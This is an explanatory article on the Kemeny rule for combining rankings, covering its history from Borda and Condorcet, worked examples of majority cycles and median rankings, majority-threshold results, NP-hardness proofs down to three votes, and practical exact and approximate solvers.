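# The Kemeny rule for consensus rankings and its weaknesses

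## Ranked votes, duels and majority cycles

The Kemeny rule combines many rankings of the same candidates into one. A ranking's score is the number of voters who disagree with its order of a pair of candidates, added up over all pairs, and the ranking with the lowest score wins. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can get from its members' preferences or judgements to a collective decision. It is named after the mathematician John Kemeny, who set it out in 1959, but the idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1780s France.

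The voters and candidates can be people, as when a committee ranks job applicants, but they don't have to be. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) lists applications in metasearch engines, where each search engine's list of results acts as a vote, as well as in sports competitions and computational biology.

### Votes and duels

A vote here is one voter's strict ranking of all the candidates, with no ties. The vote abc ranks a above b and b above c. With m candidates there are m! possible votes, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. This gives 6 votes for three candidates, 24 for four, and more than 3.6 million for ten. The aggregation problem is to combine a collection of votes into a single ranking of the same form. This requires more than electing someone to a single post, because the lower places must be justified as well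 as the first. When two or more rankings have equally good claims, a rule may return all of them.

The most familiar way to count votes is plurality, which looks only at first places. In 1770 the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda read a paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris explaining what goes wrong with it. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates Borda's complaint with 21 voters:

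| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | bca |
| 7 | acb |
| 6 | cba |
| 1 | abc |

Of 21 voters, eight put candidate a first, seven put b first and six put c first, so plurality yields the ranking abc. Yet 13 voters put a last. Everyone who puts b first prefers c to a, and all but one of those who put a first prefer c to b. Candidate c therefore looks like the natural compromise, but plurality ranks it last.

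A duel compares two candidates head to head across all votes. It needs no extra round of voting, since each ranking already shows which of the two that voter prefers. In the example, c beats a, c beats b, and b beats a, each by 13 votes to 8. The margin of a duel is the winner's votes minus the loser's, which is 5 in all three. With m candidates there are m(m−1)/2 duels, or 45 for ten candidates.

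A candidate who wins every duel by a majority is a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, because two of them would each have to beat the other. In the example, the Condorcet winner is c, and the duels together give the ranking cba, the reverse of the plurality result.

### Points by place, or majorities in duels

Borda's own remedy, the Borda rule, ranks candidates by their total points. Each vote gives m−1 points to the first of m candidates, m−2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The 21 voters give c 26 points, b 21 and a 16.

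A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points to each place on a vote, never more for a lower place than for a higher one, and ranks candidates by their totals. The Borda rule is the one with equal steps between places. Plurality is the extreme case, with one point for first place and none for the rest. Formula One motor racing, where the races act as the voters, has since 2010 given 25 points for a win, 18 for second place and 15 for third, with smaller steps further down.

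Because of that spacing, a candidate's Borda points on any single vote equal the number of candidates ranked below it, which is the number of duels in which that vote counts in its favour. A candidate's Borda total is therefore the number of votes it collects across all its duels. For example, c's 26 points are its 13 votes against a plus its 13 against b. Plurality scores, by contrast, cannot be worked out from the duels.

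Borda and Condorcet were therefore drawing on the same numbers and disagreed about how to use them. Borda added up a candidate's votes from every duel. Condorcet wanted to know who had won each one, and held that a candidate with a majority over every rival belongs in first place. In a paper of 1788 he attacked the points method with an election between Peter, Paul and Jack:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
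|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. The Borda rule nonetheless puts Paul first, with 109 points to Peter's 101. Any other positional scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second also puts Paul ahead, because both men are ranked last on 11 ballots, but Paul has 39 first places and 31 seconds while Peter has 31 firsts and 39 seconds.

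Paul's lead under the Borda rule comes entirely from his votes against Jack. He loses to Peter by one vote but beats Jack 69 to 12, with nine more votes than Peter gets against Jack. The Borda rule counts those extra votes in Paul's favor, which outweighs his loss to Peter. Condorcet objected that Jack has no bearing on whether Peter or Paul is better, and that such a method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments". Young reads the passage as a forerunner of the independence condition that Kenneth Arrow made famous in the twentieth century.

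How damaging this is depends on what one thinks the extra votes mean. Suppose three voters submit abc and two submit bca. A majority ranks a first, yet b wins under the Borda rule by 7 points to 6. A follower of Condorcet would see that as a plain failure. But nobody puts b last, while two of the five voters put a last. Brandt and colleagues note that some people describe the Borda rule as a compromise that takes minority views into account even against a united majority.

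A Condorcet winner never finishes last in a Borda count. It gets more than half the votes in each of its duels, while candidates on average get exactly half, so its Borda total is above average.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, trace two lasting schools of thought about collective decisions to Borda and Condorcet, and find a difficulty in each. The Borda rule may fail to choose a Condorcet winner, while Condorcet's principle gives no guidance when there is no such candidate, which can happen with only three voters.

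### When majorities run in a circle

Let the three votes be abc, bca and cab. The first and third voters prefer a to b, so a wins that duel 2 to 1. The first and second prefer b to c, so b beats c. The second and third prefer c to a, so c beats a, and the three results form a loop called a majority cycle.

Each voter's preferences are consistent, but a different pair of voters makes up each majority, so the majority preferences can form a cycle. A ranking cannot contain a cycle. If it places a above b and b above c, it must also place a above c, and here two of the three voters prefer c to a. Each of the six possible rankings contradicts at least one majority, so majority rule decides every pair but produces no ranking. It produces no winner either, because whichever candidate is placed first, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

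With more voters and candidates, the majorities in a cycle can be much larger. Brandt and colleagues describe an election with ten voters and ten candidates, where each vote after the first is the previous vote with the bottom candidate moved to the top. Whoever wins, nine of the ten voters prefer the same other candidate. If that candidate replaced the winner, a different group of nine would want to switch again.

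In the three-vote cycle, each candidate has one first place, one second and one third, so every positional scoring rule produces a three-way tie. No rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can separate the three, because the votes are symmetric among them.

Most cycles are less even than that, and a rule can use the differences in margin to choose a ranking. Of the 60 voters in Condorcet's own example, 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a, so the margins are 6, 24 and 10. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so Condorcet proposed dropping the weakest, a over b. The other two put b above c and c above a, which gives the ranking bca.

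This method is complete for three candidates. With more candidates, several cycles can share the same duels, and overruling one majority may break two cycles or leave another intact. Young thinks Condorcet became confused at this point and did not reach the right answer. The larger problem requires a measure of how far a whole ranking departs from the votes.

### The distance between two rankings

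The Kendall tau distance supplies the measure. It is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in different orders, and it takes its name from the statistician Maurice Kendall, who introduced it in 1938. Take the rankings abcd and cadb. Four candidates make six pairs:

| Pair | Order in abcd | Order in cadb | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a above b | a above b | yes |
| a, c | a above c | c above a | no |
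| a, d | a above d | a above d | yes |
| b, c | b above c | c above b | no |
| b, d | b above d | d above b | no |
| c, d | c above d | c above d | yes |

The two rankings disagree on three pairs, so the distance is 3. This is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, which is why it is sometimes called the swap distance. Swapping b and c in abcd gives acbd, then swapping a and c gives cabd, and swapping b and d gives cadb. Fewer swaps would not be enough, because each one changes the order of only one pair. The distance ranges from 0, for identical rankings, to m(m−1)/2, for a ranking and its reverse. With four candidates, the maximum is 6.

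A disagreement near the top of a ranking counts the same as one near the bottom. The rankings bacd and abdc are both at distance 1 from abcd, although bacd has a new winner and abdc only swaps the bottom two candidates. Moving d from last place to first, which turns abcd into dabc, changes the ranking by a distance of 3, and so does moving a from first place to last. The Kemeny rule adds up these distances to the votes, so it also treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike.

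### From Condorcet to Kemeny

Condorcet published his main work on voting, an essay on applying probability theory to majority decisions, in 1785. He asked which decision is most likely to be right when voters sometimes err, and his three-candidate recipe came from that question. Borda's paper had reached print only the year before. The two men belonged to rival camps in the Academy, and Condorcet's essay sarcastically calls the points system the method of a famous mathematician, without naming Borda.

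Kemeny approached the problem differently in *Mathematics without Numbers*, a 1959 article in *Daedalus*. He treated the rankings of a group of experts as data and looked for the ranking that best averages them. This required a measure of the distance between rankings, which he derived from axioms that included the triangle inequality (going from one ranking to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly). For strict rankings, his distance is twice the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and the doubling does not affect which ranking is closest. His distance also covers rankings with ties. He left open whether to minimise the sum of the distances, which gives a median, or the sum of their squares, which gives a mean. The Kemeny rule uses the median. Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave a fuller account in their 1962 book *Mathematical Models in the Social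 Sciences*.

According to Young and Levenglick, Kemeny did not mention that his median always puts a Condorcet winner first. They considered this an excellent reason to prefer the median to the mean, and it connected Kemeny's statistical idea to the eighteenth-century dispute. A decade later, Young (1988) argued in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet had already proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, and that this rule is Kemeny's. Some writers therefore call it the Kemeny–Young rule. The attribution to Condorcet depends on interpretation, since his argument for more than three candidates is obscure. Brandt and colleagues say more cautiously that the rule appears implicitly in Condorcet's works and that Kemeny first defined it formally.

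## How the Kemeny rule finds the median ranking

The Kemeny ranking is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes, and the candidate at its top is the Kemeny winner. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives both this definition and an equivalent one that uses only the margins of the duels. The second definition makes it easier to see what happens when the majorities form a cycle.

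### Nine votes, two ways of scoring

Suppose nine voters rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | abc |
| 4 | bca |
| 3 | cab |

The ranking bca is identical to four of the votes. It differs from abc on two pairs, because it puts a below both b and c, and from cab on two pairs, because it puts b above both c and a. Its total distance is therefore 2×2 + 4×0 + 3×2 = 10.

Counting by pairs instead of by votes gives the same total. The three duels come out as follows:

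| Duel | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 5 to 4 | 1 |
| b beats c | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| c beats a | 7 to 2 | 5 |

For the ranking bca, five voters disagree with putting b above a, three with putting b above c, and two with putting c above a, so the total is again 10.

A ranking that agreed with all three majorities would disagree only with the smaller side in each duel, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The majorities form a cycle, so no such ranking exists, but 9 is still a floor that every ranking has to start from. A ranking overrules a majority when it puts the loser of a duel above the winner. It then disagrees with the larger side instead of the smaller one, which adds the margin of that duel to the 9:

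| Ranking | Total distance | Majorities overruled | Sum of their margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 10 | a over b | 1 |
| cab | 12 | b over c | 3 |
| cba | 13 | a over b, b over c | 4 |
| abc | 14 | c over a | 5 |
| bac | 15 | a over b, c over a | 6 |
| acb | 17 | b over c, c over a | 8 |

The same holds for any number of votes and candidates. Write N(x,y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then, for any ranking,

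total distance = (sum of the smaller of N(x,y) and N(y,x) over all pairs) + (sum of the margins of the majorities it overrules).

The first sum depends only on the votes, so it is the same for every ranking. The ranking with the least total distance is therefore also the one with the least total margin of overruled majorities.

The Kemeny result can therefore be computed from the margins alone. Adding two exactly opposite votes, such as abc and cba, leaves every margin unchanged and so cannot change the outcome. The margins also do not depend on where in a vote two candidates appear, so the rule gives the top and bottom of a vote equal weight, a choice that rests on its own axioms.

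In the nine-vote example the Kemeny ranking is bca, so b wins and a comes last, even though a majority prefers a to b. The three majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of them, and the majority for a over b is the smallest. A ranking that put a above b would contradict the six voters who prefer b to c or the seven who prefer c to a. The Borda rule, by comparison, leaves b and c tied on 10 points each, with a on 7.

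Condorcet, too, proposed dropping the weakest majority when there are three candidates. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) names Kemeny's rule and six other modern rules that do the same in that case. One of the six is ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from the largest margin down and skips any that would close a loop. Three candidates are therefore too few to tell these rules apart. With more candidates, the Kemeny rule can overrule one very large majority to keep many small ones, as a later example shows.

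### Why the result is a median

The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, the middle number. Its distances to the three numbers add up to 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, and no other point has a smaller total. The mean, 4, has a total of 10.

If a point lies to the left of the median, moving it slightly to the right brings it closer to more than half of the numbers and takes it farther from the others by the same amount, so the total distance falls. The total keeps falling until there are equally many numbers on each side. The median, which splits the numbers in half, is therefore also the point with the least total distance to them, an observation that Hudry, Leclerc and colleagues (2004) credit to Laplace in *Médianes métriques et latticielles*.

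A median of a set of numbers minimizes the total distance to them. This definition also works for rankings, even though they don't lie along a line and so have no middle one, because we can measure the distance between two rankings with the Kendall tau distance. A Kemeny ranking is a median in the sense that it minimizes the total Kendall tau distance to the input rankings.

The analogy also covers ties. For the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 9, every point from 2 to 5 has the same total distance, 11, and any of them could serve as the median. Something similar happens with two votes. Take abcd and cadb, the two rankings compared earlier. They agree on three pairs (a above b, a above d and c above d) and split one against one on the other three, where either order costs the same. Five rankings respect the three agreed pairs, and all five have a total distance of 3:

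- abcd
- acbd
- acdb
- cabd
- cadb

Both of the original votes are on the list. Peters notes that this is always so when there are only two votes.

Ties can also arise with an odd number of votes, when no single duel is tied. In the three-vote cycle of abc, bca and cab, each of the votes has a total distance of 4 and the other three rankings have 5. All three votes are therefore Kemeny rankings, and each candidate comes first in one of them. When rankings tie, the rule returns all of them and doesn't specify a tie-break. A committee that needs a single ranking has to add its own, such as drawing lots or giving one member a casting vote.

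### Neighbours follow the majority

The argument about small steps also applies to rankings. The smallest step is to swap two neighbours, which changes the order of only that pair. Suppose a ranking has y immediately above x, but x beats y by a margin of 5. Swapping them lowers the total distance by 5, so the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

So every candidate in a Kemeny ranking beats or ties with the one immediately below. If two neighbours tie, swapping them gives another Kemeny ranking. The rule overrules a majority's preference between two candidates only when at least one other candidate is ranked between them. In the nine-vote example, where the ranking is b, c, a, majorities prefer b to c and c to a, and the rule overrules the majority that prefers a to b.

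The converse holds for points on a line, where any point that no small step improves is a median, but it fails for rankings. A ranking that no swap of neighbours improves may still be a bad one. In the nine-vote example, most voters prefer a to b and most prefer b to c, so swapping either pair of neighbours in abc raises the total from 14, to 15 for bac or 17 for acb. Yet bca has a total of 10. To get from abc to bca by swapping neighbours, a has to move down past b, which raises the total, before moving down past c, which lowers it by more. This is part of why finding the minimum can take a lot of computation when there are many candidates.

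The swap argument still shows that a Condorcet winner comes first in every Kemeny ranking. If a ranking puts the Condorcet winner anywhere else, some candidate stands immediately above it. The Condorcet winner beats that candidate, so swapping the two lowers the total. By the same reasoning, a candidate who loses every duel comes last.

Next suppose that no duel is tied and that the majorities contain no cycles. In a Kemeny ranking, each candidate beats the one directly below. If a lower candidate beat a higher one, that win would complete a cycle with the chain of wins between them. Since there are no cycles, the Kemeny ranking agrees with every majority.

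A cycle can occur only if at least one duel is fairly close. In a cycle of three, each voter agrees with at most two of the majorities, so the three winning shares add up to at most 200%, and at least one of them is two thirds or less. If no duel is tied, the candidates in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle of their own. So if the winner of every duel has more than two thirds of the voters, there is no cycle and the Kemeny ranking follows the majorities. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier also state this result in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* (2010).

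A cycle among some candidates need not affect how the others are ranked either. Suppose the candidates fall into two groups, and everyone in the first beats everyone in the second. If a ranking put anyone from the second group above anyone from the first, some member of the second group would be immediately above a member of the first, and swapping them would lower the total. So every Kemeny ranking puts the whole first group above the whole second group. Michel Truchon stated this in 1998 as the extended Condorcet criterion. If five strong job applicants form a cycle among themselves but each beats all the weaker ones, the committee can rank the two groups separately and put the stronger group's list on top.

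### How large a majority the rule can overrule

If all voters prefer x to y, every Kemeny ranking has x above y. Few people would accept a rule without this property, called unanimity, but a single dissenting voter is enough to remove the guarantee. Phung and Hamel (2024) give a stronger guarantee in *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*. With m candidates, every Kemeny ranking has x above y if more than a share 1 − 1/m of voters prefer x to y. This threshold is two thirds for three candidates, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

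This number comes from a longer version of the swap argument. Suppose a Kemeny ranking has y above x, with k other candidates between them, although most voters prefer x to y. We could move x to just above y, or y to just below x. Either move reverses the order of x and y, which lowers the total distance by the margin of x over y. But the candidate that moves also changes places with all k candidates in between, which can raise the total distance.

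The two repairs together change how the ranking treats each middle candidate z, which the old ranking placed below y and above x. One repair puts x above z, and the other puts z above y. If a voter prefers x to y and ranks z between them, both changes bring the ranking closer to the vote. If that voter ranks z above both or below both, one change helps and the other hurts, so they cancel. For a voter who prefers y to x, the ranking moves further from the vote only if z is in between, and then the distance grows by 2.

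For each candidate between x and y, the two repairs together therefore add at most 2 to the total distance for every voter in the minority. They also subtract twice the margin in total. If the margin is greater than k times the size of the minority, at least one of the repairs gives a better ranking, which contradicts the assumption that the old one was a Kemeny ranking. A Kemeny ranking can therefore side with the minority on x and y only if the minority makes up at least 1/(k+2) of the voters. Since k is at most m − 2, it can never side with a minority smaller than 1/m of the voters, which includes the empty minority when voters are unanimous.

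The guarantee gets weaker as the list gets longer, because more candidates can be ranked between x and y. Phung and Hamel cite an earlier result by Robin Milosz and Hamel to show that this is a feature of the rule itself. For any even number of candidates m, there are votes in which a share of 1 − 2/m prefers x to y, yet every Kemeny ranking has y above x. With ten candidates, a majority of over 90% guarantees that x ranks above y, but a majority of 80% does not.

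In fact the rule can overrule majorities much closer to 90%. Let there be ten candidates: x, y and eight others, whom all voters rank in the same order among themselves. Nine voters submit these votes:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, then the eight |
| 4 | the eight, then x, y |
| 1 | y, then the eight, then x |

Eight of the nine voters prefer x to y, a margin of 7. But y beats each of the other eight candidates by 5 votes to 4, and each of those candidates beats x by 5 votes to 4. The ranking that starts with y, continues with the other eight candidates and ends with x contradicts only the majority for x over y, so its contradicted margins total 7. Any ranking with x above y contradicts at least one majority of margin 1 for each of the other eight candidates. If the candidate is above y, the ranking contradicts y's win over it, and if it is below y, it is also below x,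 which it beats. The contradicted margins then total at least 8. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore the vote of the one voter who prefers y to x, and it puts x last even though the other eight voters prefer x to the winner.

With more voters, the same pattern works for any majority below 90%, so Phung and Hamel's threshold cannot be lowered for ten candidates. At exactly 90%, Kemeny rankings can tie. In the earlier cycle of ten voters and ten candidates, whichever candidate is ranked first, nine voters prefer the same other candidate, so every possible ranking overrules a 90% majority. The tied Kemeny rankings differ in which majority they overrule.

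Condorcet's recipe was to drop the weakest majority, but here the Kemeny rule overrules a majority of 8 to 1 to keep sixteen majorities of 5 to 4. Ranked pairs would keep x above y, since it accepts the largest majority first. One can defend the Kemeny result on the grounds that many small pieces of evidence may outweigh a large one, but this is less convincing when the eight other candidates are nearly the same. They are clones, meaning that they stand next to one another in every vote. If only one of them had been on the list, every Kemeny ranking would have had x above y. Adding the other seven reverses that order, even though no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

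### Candidates with no close duels

The example depends on the eight close duels that x loses. If all of a candidate's duels are lopsided, a much smaller majority is enough, however long the list is. Betzler and colleagues proved this as the three-quarters majority rule. If at least three quarters of the voters are on the winning side in each of x's duels, every Kemeny ranking places x below all the candidates who beat x and above all those whom x beats. This holds even if the other candidates have close duels and cycles among themselves.

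The reason is that two majorities of three quarters must overlap in at least half of the votes. Let z be a candidate who beats x, and y one whom x beats. At least half of the voters rank z above x and x above y, and therefore z above y, so y cannot beat z. Suppose a ranking places x below a candidate whom x beats, or above one who beats x. We can sort it by swapping neighbours until all the candidates who beat x are above x and all the others are below. None of these swaps raises the total distance, and those that involve x lower it, so the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

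This fixes x's exact place. If six candidates beat x, x comes seventh in every Kemeny ranking. The six above x and those below it can then be ranked as two separate elections.

With a share below three quarters, the overlap can fall short of half, and a candidate whom x beats can then win duels against the candidates who beat x. Five candidates and ten voters are enough to show what can go wrong:

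| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 4 | pqrxy |
| 3 | xypqr |
| 3 | ypqrx |

Candidates p, q and r each beat x by 7 votes to 3, and x beats y by the same score. If the three-quarters rule required only 70%, it would therefore put x fourth and y fifth. But y beats p, q and r by 6 votes to 4 each. Putting y last overrules these three majorities, whose margins of 2 add up to 6. The ranking ypqrx overrules only the majority for x over y, which has a margin of 4. It is the unique Kemeny ranking, and it puts y first and x last. The rule fails in the same way for any share below three quarters if enough candidates take the place of p, q and r.

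For a list of known length, a share smaller than three quarters can work. If the share is only slightly smaller, y can beat each of the candidates in between by only a small margin, and it takes many such margins to outweigh the majority for x over y. Phung and Hamel (2025) used this to lower the required share in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*. When the same share applies to x's wins and losses, it must be greater than (3m − 5)/(4m − 6), where m is the number of candidates. This threshold is 71.4% for five candidates, just above the 70% in the example, and 74% for fourteen. It approaches three quarters as the list grows, so the gain is largest on short lists.

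They also showed that x's wins and losses can have different minimum majorities, as long as the two add up to at least 150%. If everyone who beats x does so with 90% of the votes, x needs only 60% against everyone else. The two majorities again share at least half the voters. This helps with a candidate near the top or bottom of the list, whose few losses or few wins may be overwhelming while the other duels are closer. But if even one of a candidate's wins is nearly tied, the losses must all be close to unanimous for the rule to apply, and vice versa.

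## Computing and checking a Kemeny ranking

The obvious way to find a Kemeny ranking is to compute the total distance of every possible ranking and keep the one with the smallest total. Ten candidates have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, which a computer can check in seconds. Twenty candidates have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a billion rankings per second would take 77 years.

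A faster method finds the best order for small groups of candidates first and uses the results for larger groups. This works because the best order for the candidates in the top places depends only on who they are, not on the order of those below. For each group, we try each member in last place, use the stored best order for the rest, and store the best result. This requires one step for each group of candidates instead of one for each ranking. Twenty candidates form about a million groups, but thirty form about a billion and a hundred form about 10³⁰. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) described a framework that could solve real-world cases exactly with up to thirty candidates.

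### Duels as arrows

The majority graph has a dot for each candidate and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each duel, labelled with the margin. A tied duel has no arrow. Take the earlier example in which four voters submit pqrxy, three submit xypqr and three submit ypqrx:

| Arrows | Margin of each |
|---|---|
| x → y | 4 |
| p → x, q → x, r → x | 4 |
| y → p, y → q, y → r | 2 |
| p → q, p → r, q → r | 10 |

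If a majority graph has no cycles, we can list the candidates so that every arrow points down the list, and that list is a Kemeny ranking. If there are cycles, every list leaves some arrows pointing up, which represent the majorities that the ranking overrules. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means finding a set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycles. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem.

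Computing a Kemeny ranking is difficult because cycles overlap. In the example, x → y → p → x is a cycle, and there are similar cycles through q and r. Reversing x → y, the arrow they share, breaks all three at a total weight of 4, while reversing the lowest-weight arrow in each gives a total of 6. The shared arrow is easy to spot here, but a graph with a hundred candidates can have up to 41,650 cycles of length three alone.

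### From many votes down to four

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which someone can confirm a yes answer in a time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem. One example is whether an election has a ranking with a total distance of at most 500, since anyone who has such a ranking can prove it by adding up the distances.

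A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them.

The 1989 proof reduces the feedback arc set problem, which was already known to be NP-hard, to finding a Kemeny ranking by turning any graph into an election. Two votes are enough to represent each arrow. For example, abcd and dcab both put a above b but disagree on every other pair, so they contribute only an arrow from a to b with margin 2. A fast algorithm for Kemeny rankings would therefore solve the feedback arc set problem for any graph.

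This takes many votes, and Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) point out in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that even the most economical construction needs more as the number of candidates grows. The 1989 result therefore left open whether the problem is still hard in metasearch, where a handful of search engines rank hundreds of pages.

Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, showed that four votes are enough. They put an extra candidate in the middle of each arrow, so that i → j becomes i → v → j. This doesn't change how many arrows have to be reversed, but it makes the graph simple enough for four votes to produce. Two votes list the original candidates in opposite orders, each followed immediately by the midpoints of its outgoing arrows. The other two do the same with incoming arrows, whose midpoints go immediately above the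 candidate. (Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng later corrected a small error in the proof.)

Adding two opposite votes does not change any margin, so the result extends to every even number of votes from six up. With two votes the problem is trivial, because either vote is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues left the case of three votes open.

Odd numbers of votes are harder because no duel can be tied. Every pair of candidates therefore has an arrow, and a proof cannot leave out unneeded ones. Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer each showed in 2006 that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard even for such complete graphs. However, a few votes cannot produce all of these graphs. Three votes can produce every one with up to seven candidates, but not every one with eight. Bachmeier and colleagues found that seven votes could produce the graphs needed for a version of Conitzer's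 proof. This settled all odd numbers from seven up but left three and five open.

### Three votes are enough

In July 2026, Peters proved that the problem is NP-complete for three votes. Adding a pair of opposite votes extends the result to five. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore easy for one or two votes and NP-hard for any fixed number of three or more.

The proof starts from MAX CUT, another NP-complete problem. Given a network of points joined by lines, the task is to divide the points into a left and a right group so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Peters translates any such network into an election with three votes.

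The main component is a small election with six candidates and the votes aefbcd, bdface and cdeabf. Every pairwise contest ends 2 to 1. The majorities follow alphabetical order, except that d beats a, e beats b and f beats c. Every ranking overrules at least three majorities, and of the 720 possible rankings, only abcdef and daebfc overrule exactly three. The election therefore has exactly two Kemeny rankings, which can represent the two options in a binary choice.

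The full construction has one switch for each point in the network. The order abcdef puts the point on the left and daebfc puts it on the right. Each letter now represents a large block of candidates, so any other order would add more disagreements with the voters than the rest of the election could offset.

Each line in the network gets two more candidates. One adds less to the total distance if at least one end of the line is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both add less only when the ends are on different sides. Each line between the two sides therefore lowers the total by the same amount, so a Kemeny ranking gives a division with as many of these lines as possible.

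OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction, and Peters simplified it with help from that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters and Claude models also formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Madarasi (2026) proved the result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, also starting from MAX CUT. The paper adds that even with three votes, it is hard to tell whether a given candidate is a Kemeny winner, or whether one candidate must rank above another. These questions are complete for a class that contains NP and is probably larger, partly because they involve comparing two minima, such as the smallest total distance overall and the smallest with a given candidate on top.

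The problem is easy when the winner of every duel has more than two thirds of the votes, since cycles are then impossible. Madarasi showed that for any fixed number of votes, three or more, the problem remains NP-hard if the guaranteed share is two thirds or less. With nine votes, for example, the problem is easy if every duel's winner gets at least seven votes, but it can be hard when every winner gets exactly six.

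### Disputing a result

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. Madarasi showed that this holds even with three votes. The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains the problems for which someone can quickly confirm a no answer.

To refute the announced ranking, the losing candidate therefore needs only one ranking with a smaller total distance, which anyone can verify by adding up the distances. In the earlier example with nine votes, if the office had announced abc, with a total of 14, the candidate could refute it by pointing to bca, with a total of 10. Finding such a ranking is harder. Simple checks can miss the error, since swapping any two neighbouring candidates in abc doesn't lower its total.

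If the published ranking is correct, the office can sometimes give a short proof of it. In the six-candidate election above, the majorities contain three cycles that share no duel: d → a → b → d, e → b → c → e and f → c → d → f. Every ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, so a ranking that overrules only three in total is optimal. But no kind of short proof can work for every election unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few complexity theorists believe. In a difficult case, the candidate may have to repeat the whole computation or trust the office.

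Finding a ranking that scores better than the published one shows that the published ranking is wrong, but not that the challenger won, because the true Kemeny ranking may put someone else first. A published ranking can also be correct even though another Kemeny ranking ties with it and puts the challenger first.

### Exact solutions in practice

NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. The elections in these proofs are artificial, and real votes are often much easier to combine.

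Exact solvers usually treat the task as an integer programme. For each pair of candidates, a variable x_ab equals 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise, with x_ab + x_ba = 1. For any three candidates, the condition x_ab + x_bc + x_ca ≥ 1 rules out a loop. Longer loops need no separate conditions, because they always contain a loop of three. With a hundred candidates, there are 323,400 loop conditions. The solver looks for the values that satisfy them all with the smallest total distance.

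Solvers often begin by letting the zero-one variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives a lower bound on the total distance. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it is a Kemeny ranking. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, tried this on 37 web searches, each combining results from four search engines and covering about 315 pages on average. The fractional version reached the minimum total distance every time.

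Phung and Hamel's *Efficient space reduction techniques* describes how to shrink the problem before the solver starts. It extends the majority thresholds described earlier into a test that compares the margin of x over y with the largest possible offset from candidates ranked between them. Each pair the test settles leaves fewer candidates that could be ranked between other pairs, so repeating the test settles more pairs. The candidates then split into blocks whose order is known, and the solver handles each block separately.

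They tested the method on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They left out elections with fewer than 20 candidates and those that the basic majority comparison already split into blocks of one or two candidates. More than 5,300 elections remained, and the solver exceeded its five-minute limit on four of them. More than 800 had between 321 and 1,080 candidates (356 on average). The whole computation for these took less than four seconds on average on a laptop.

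The amount of agreement can matter more than the number of candidates. Phung and Hamel also generated elections with 500 candidates and ten votes, using the Mallows model, in which votes scatter at random around one underlying ranking. Each additional pair on which a vote differs from that ranking multiplies the vote's probability by a number θ. Values near 0 give almost identical votes, while θ = 1 gives completely random ones. These are the average sizes of the largest block left after the reduction:

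| θ | Candidates in the largest block |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 496 |

At θ = 0.95, the reduction settled the order of 95% of all pairs, but the other 5% still linked almost all the candidates into one block. In a separate test with only 100 candidates, four elections exceeded the time limit. Each had five votes that were close to random (θ = 0.98).

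### Approximate solutions

An approximation algorithm guarantees a total distance within some factor of the minimum. Dwork and colleagues achieve a factor of 2 by replacing the Kendall tau distance with the Spearman footrule distance, which adds up how many places each candidate moves between two rankings. Between abcd and cadb, a and d each move one place and b and c each move two, so the footrule distance is 6, while the Kendall tau distance is 3.

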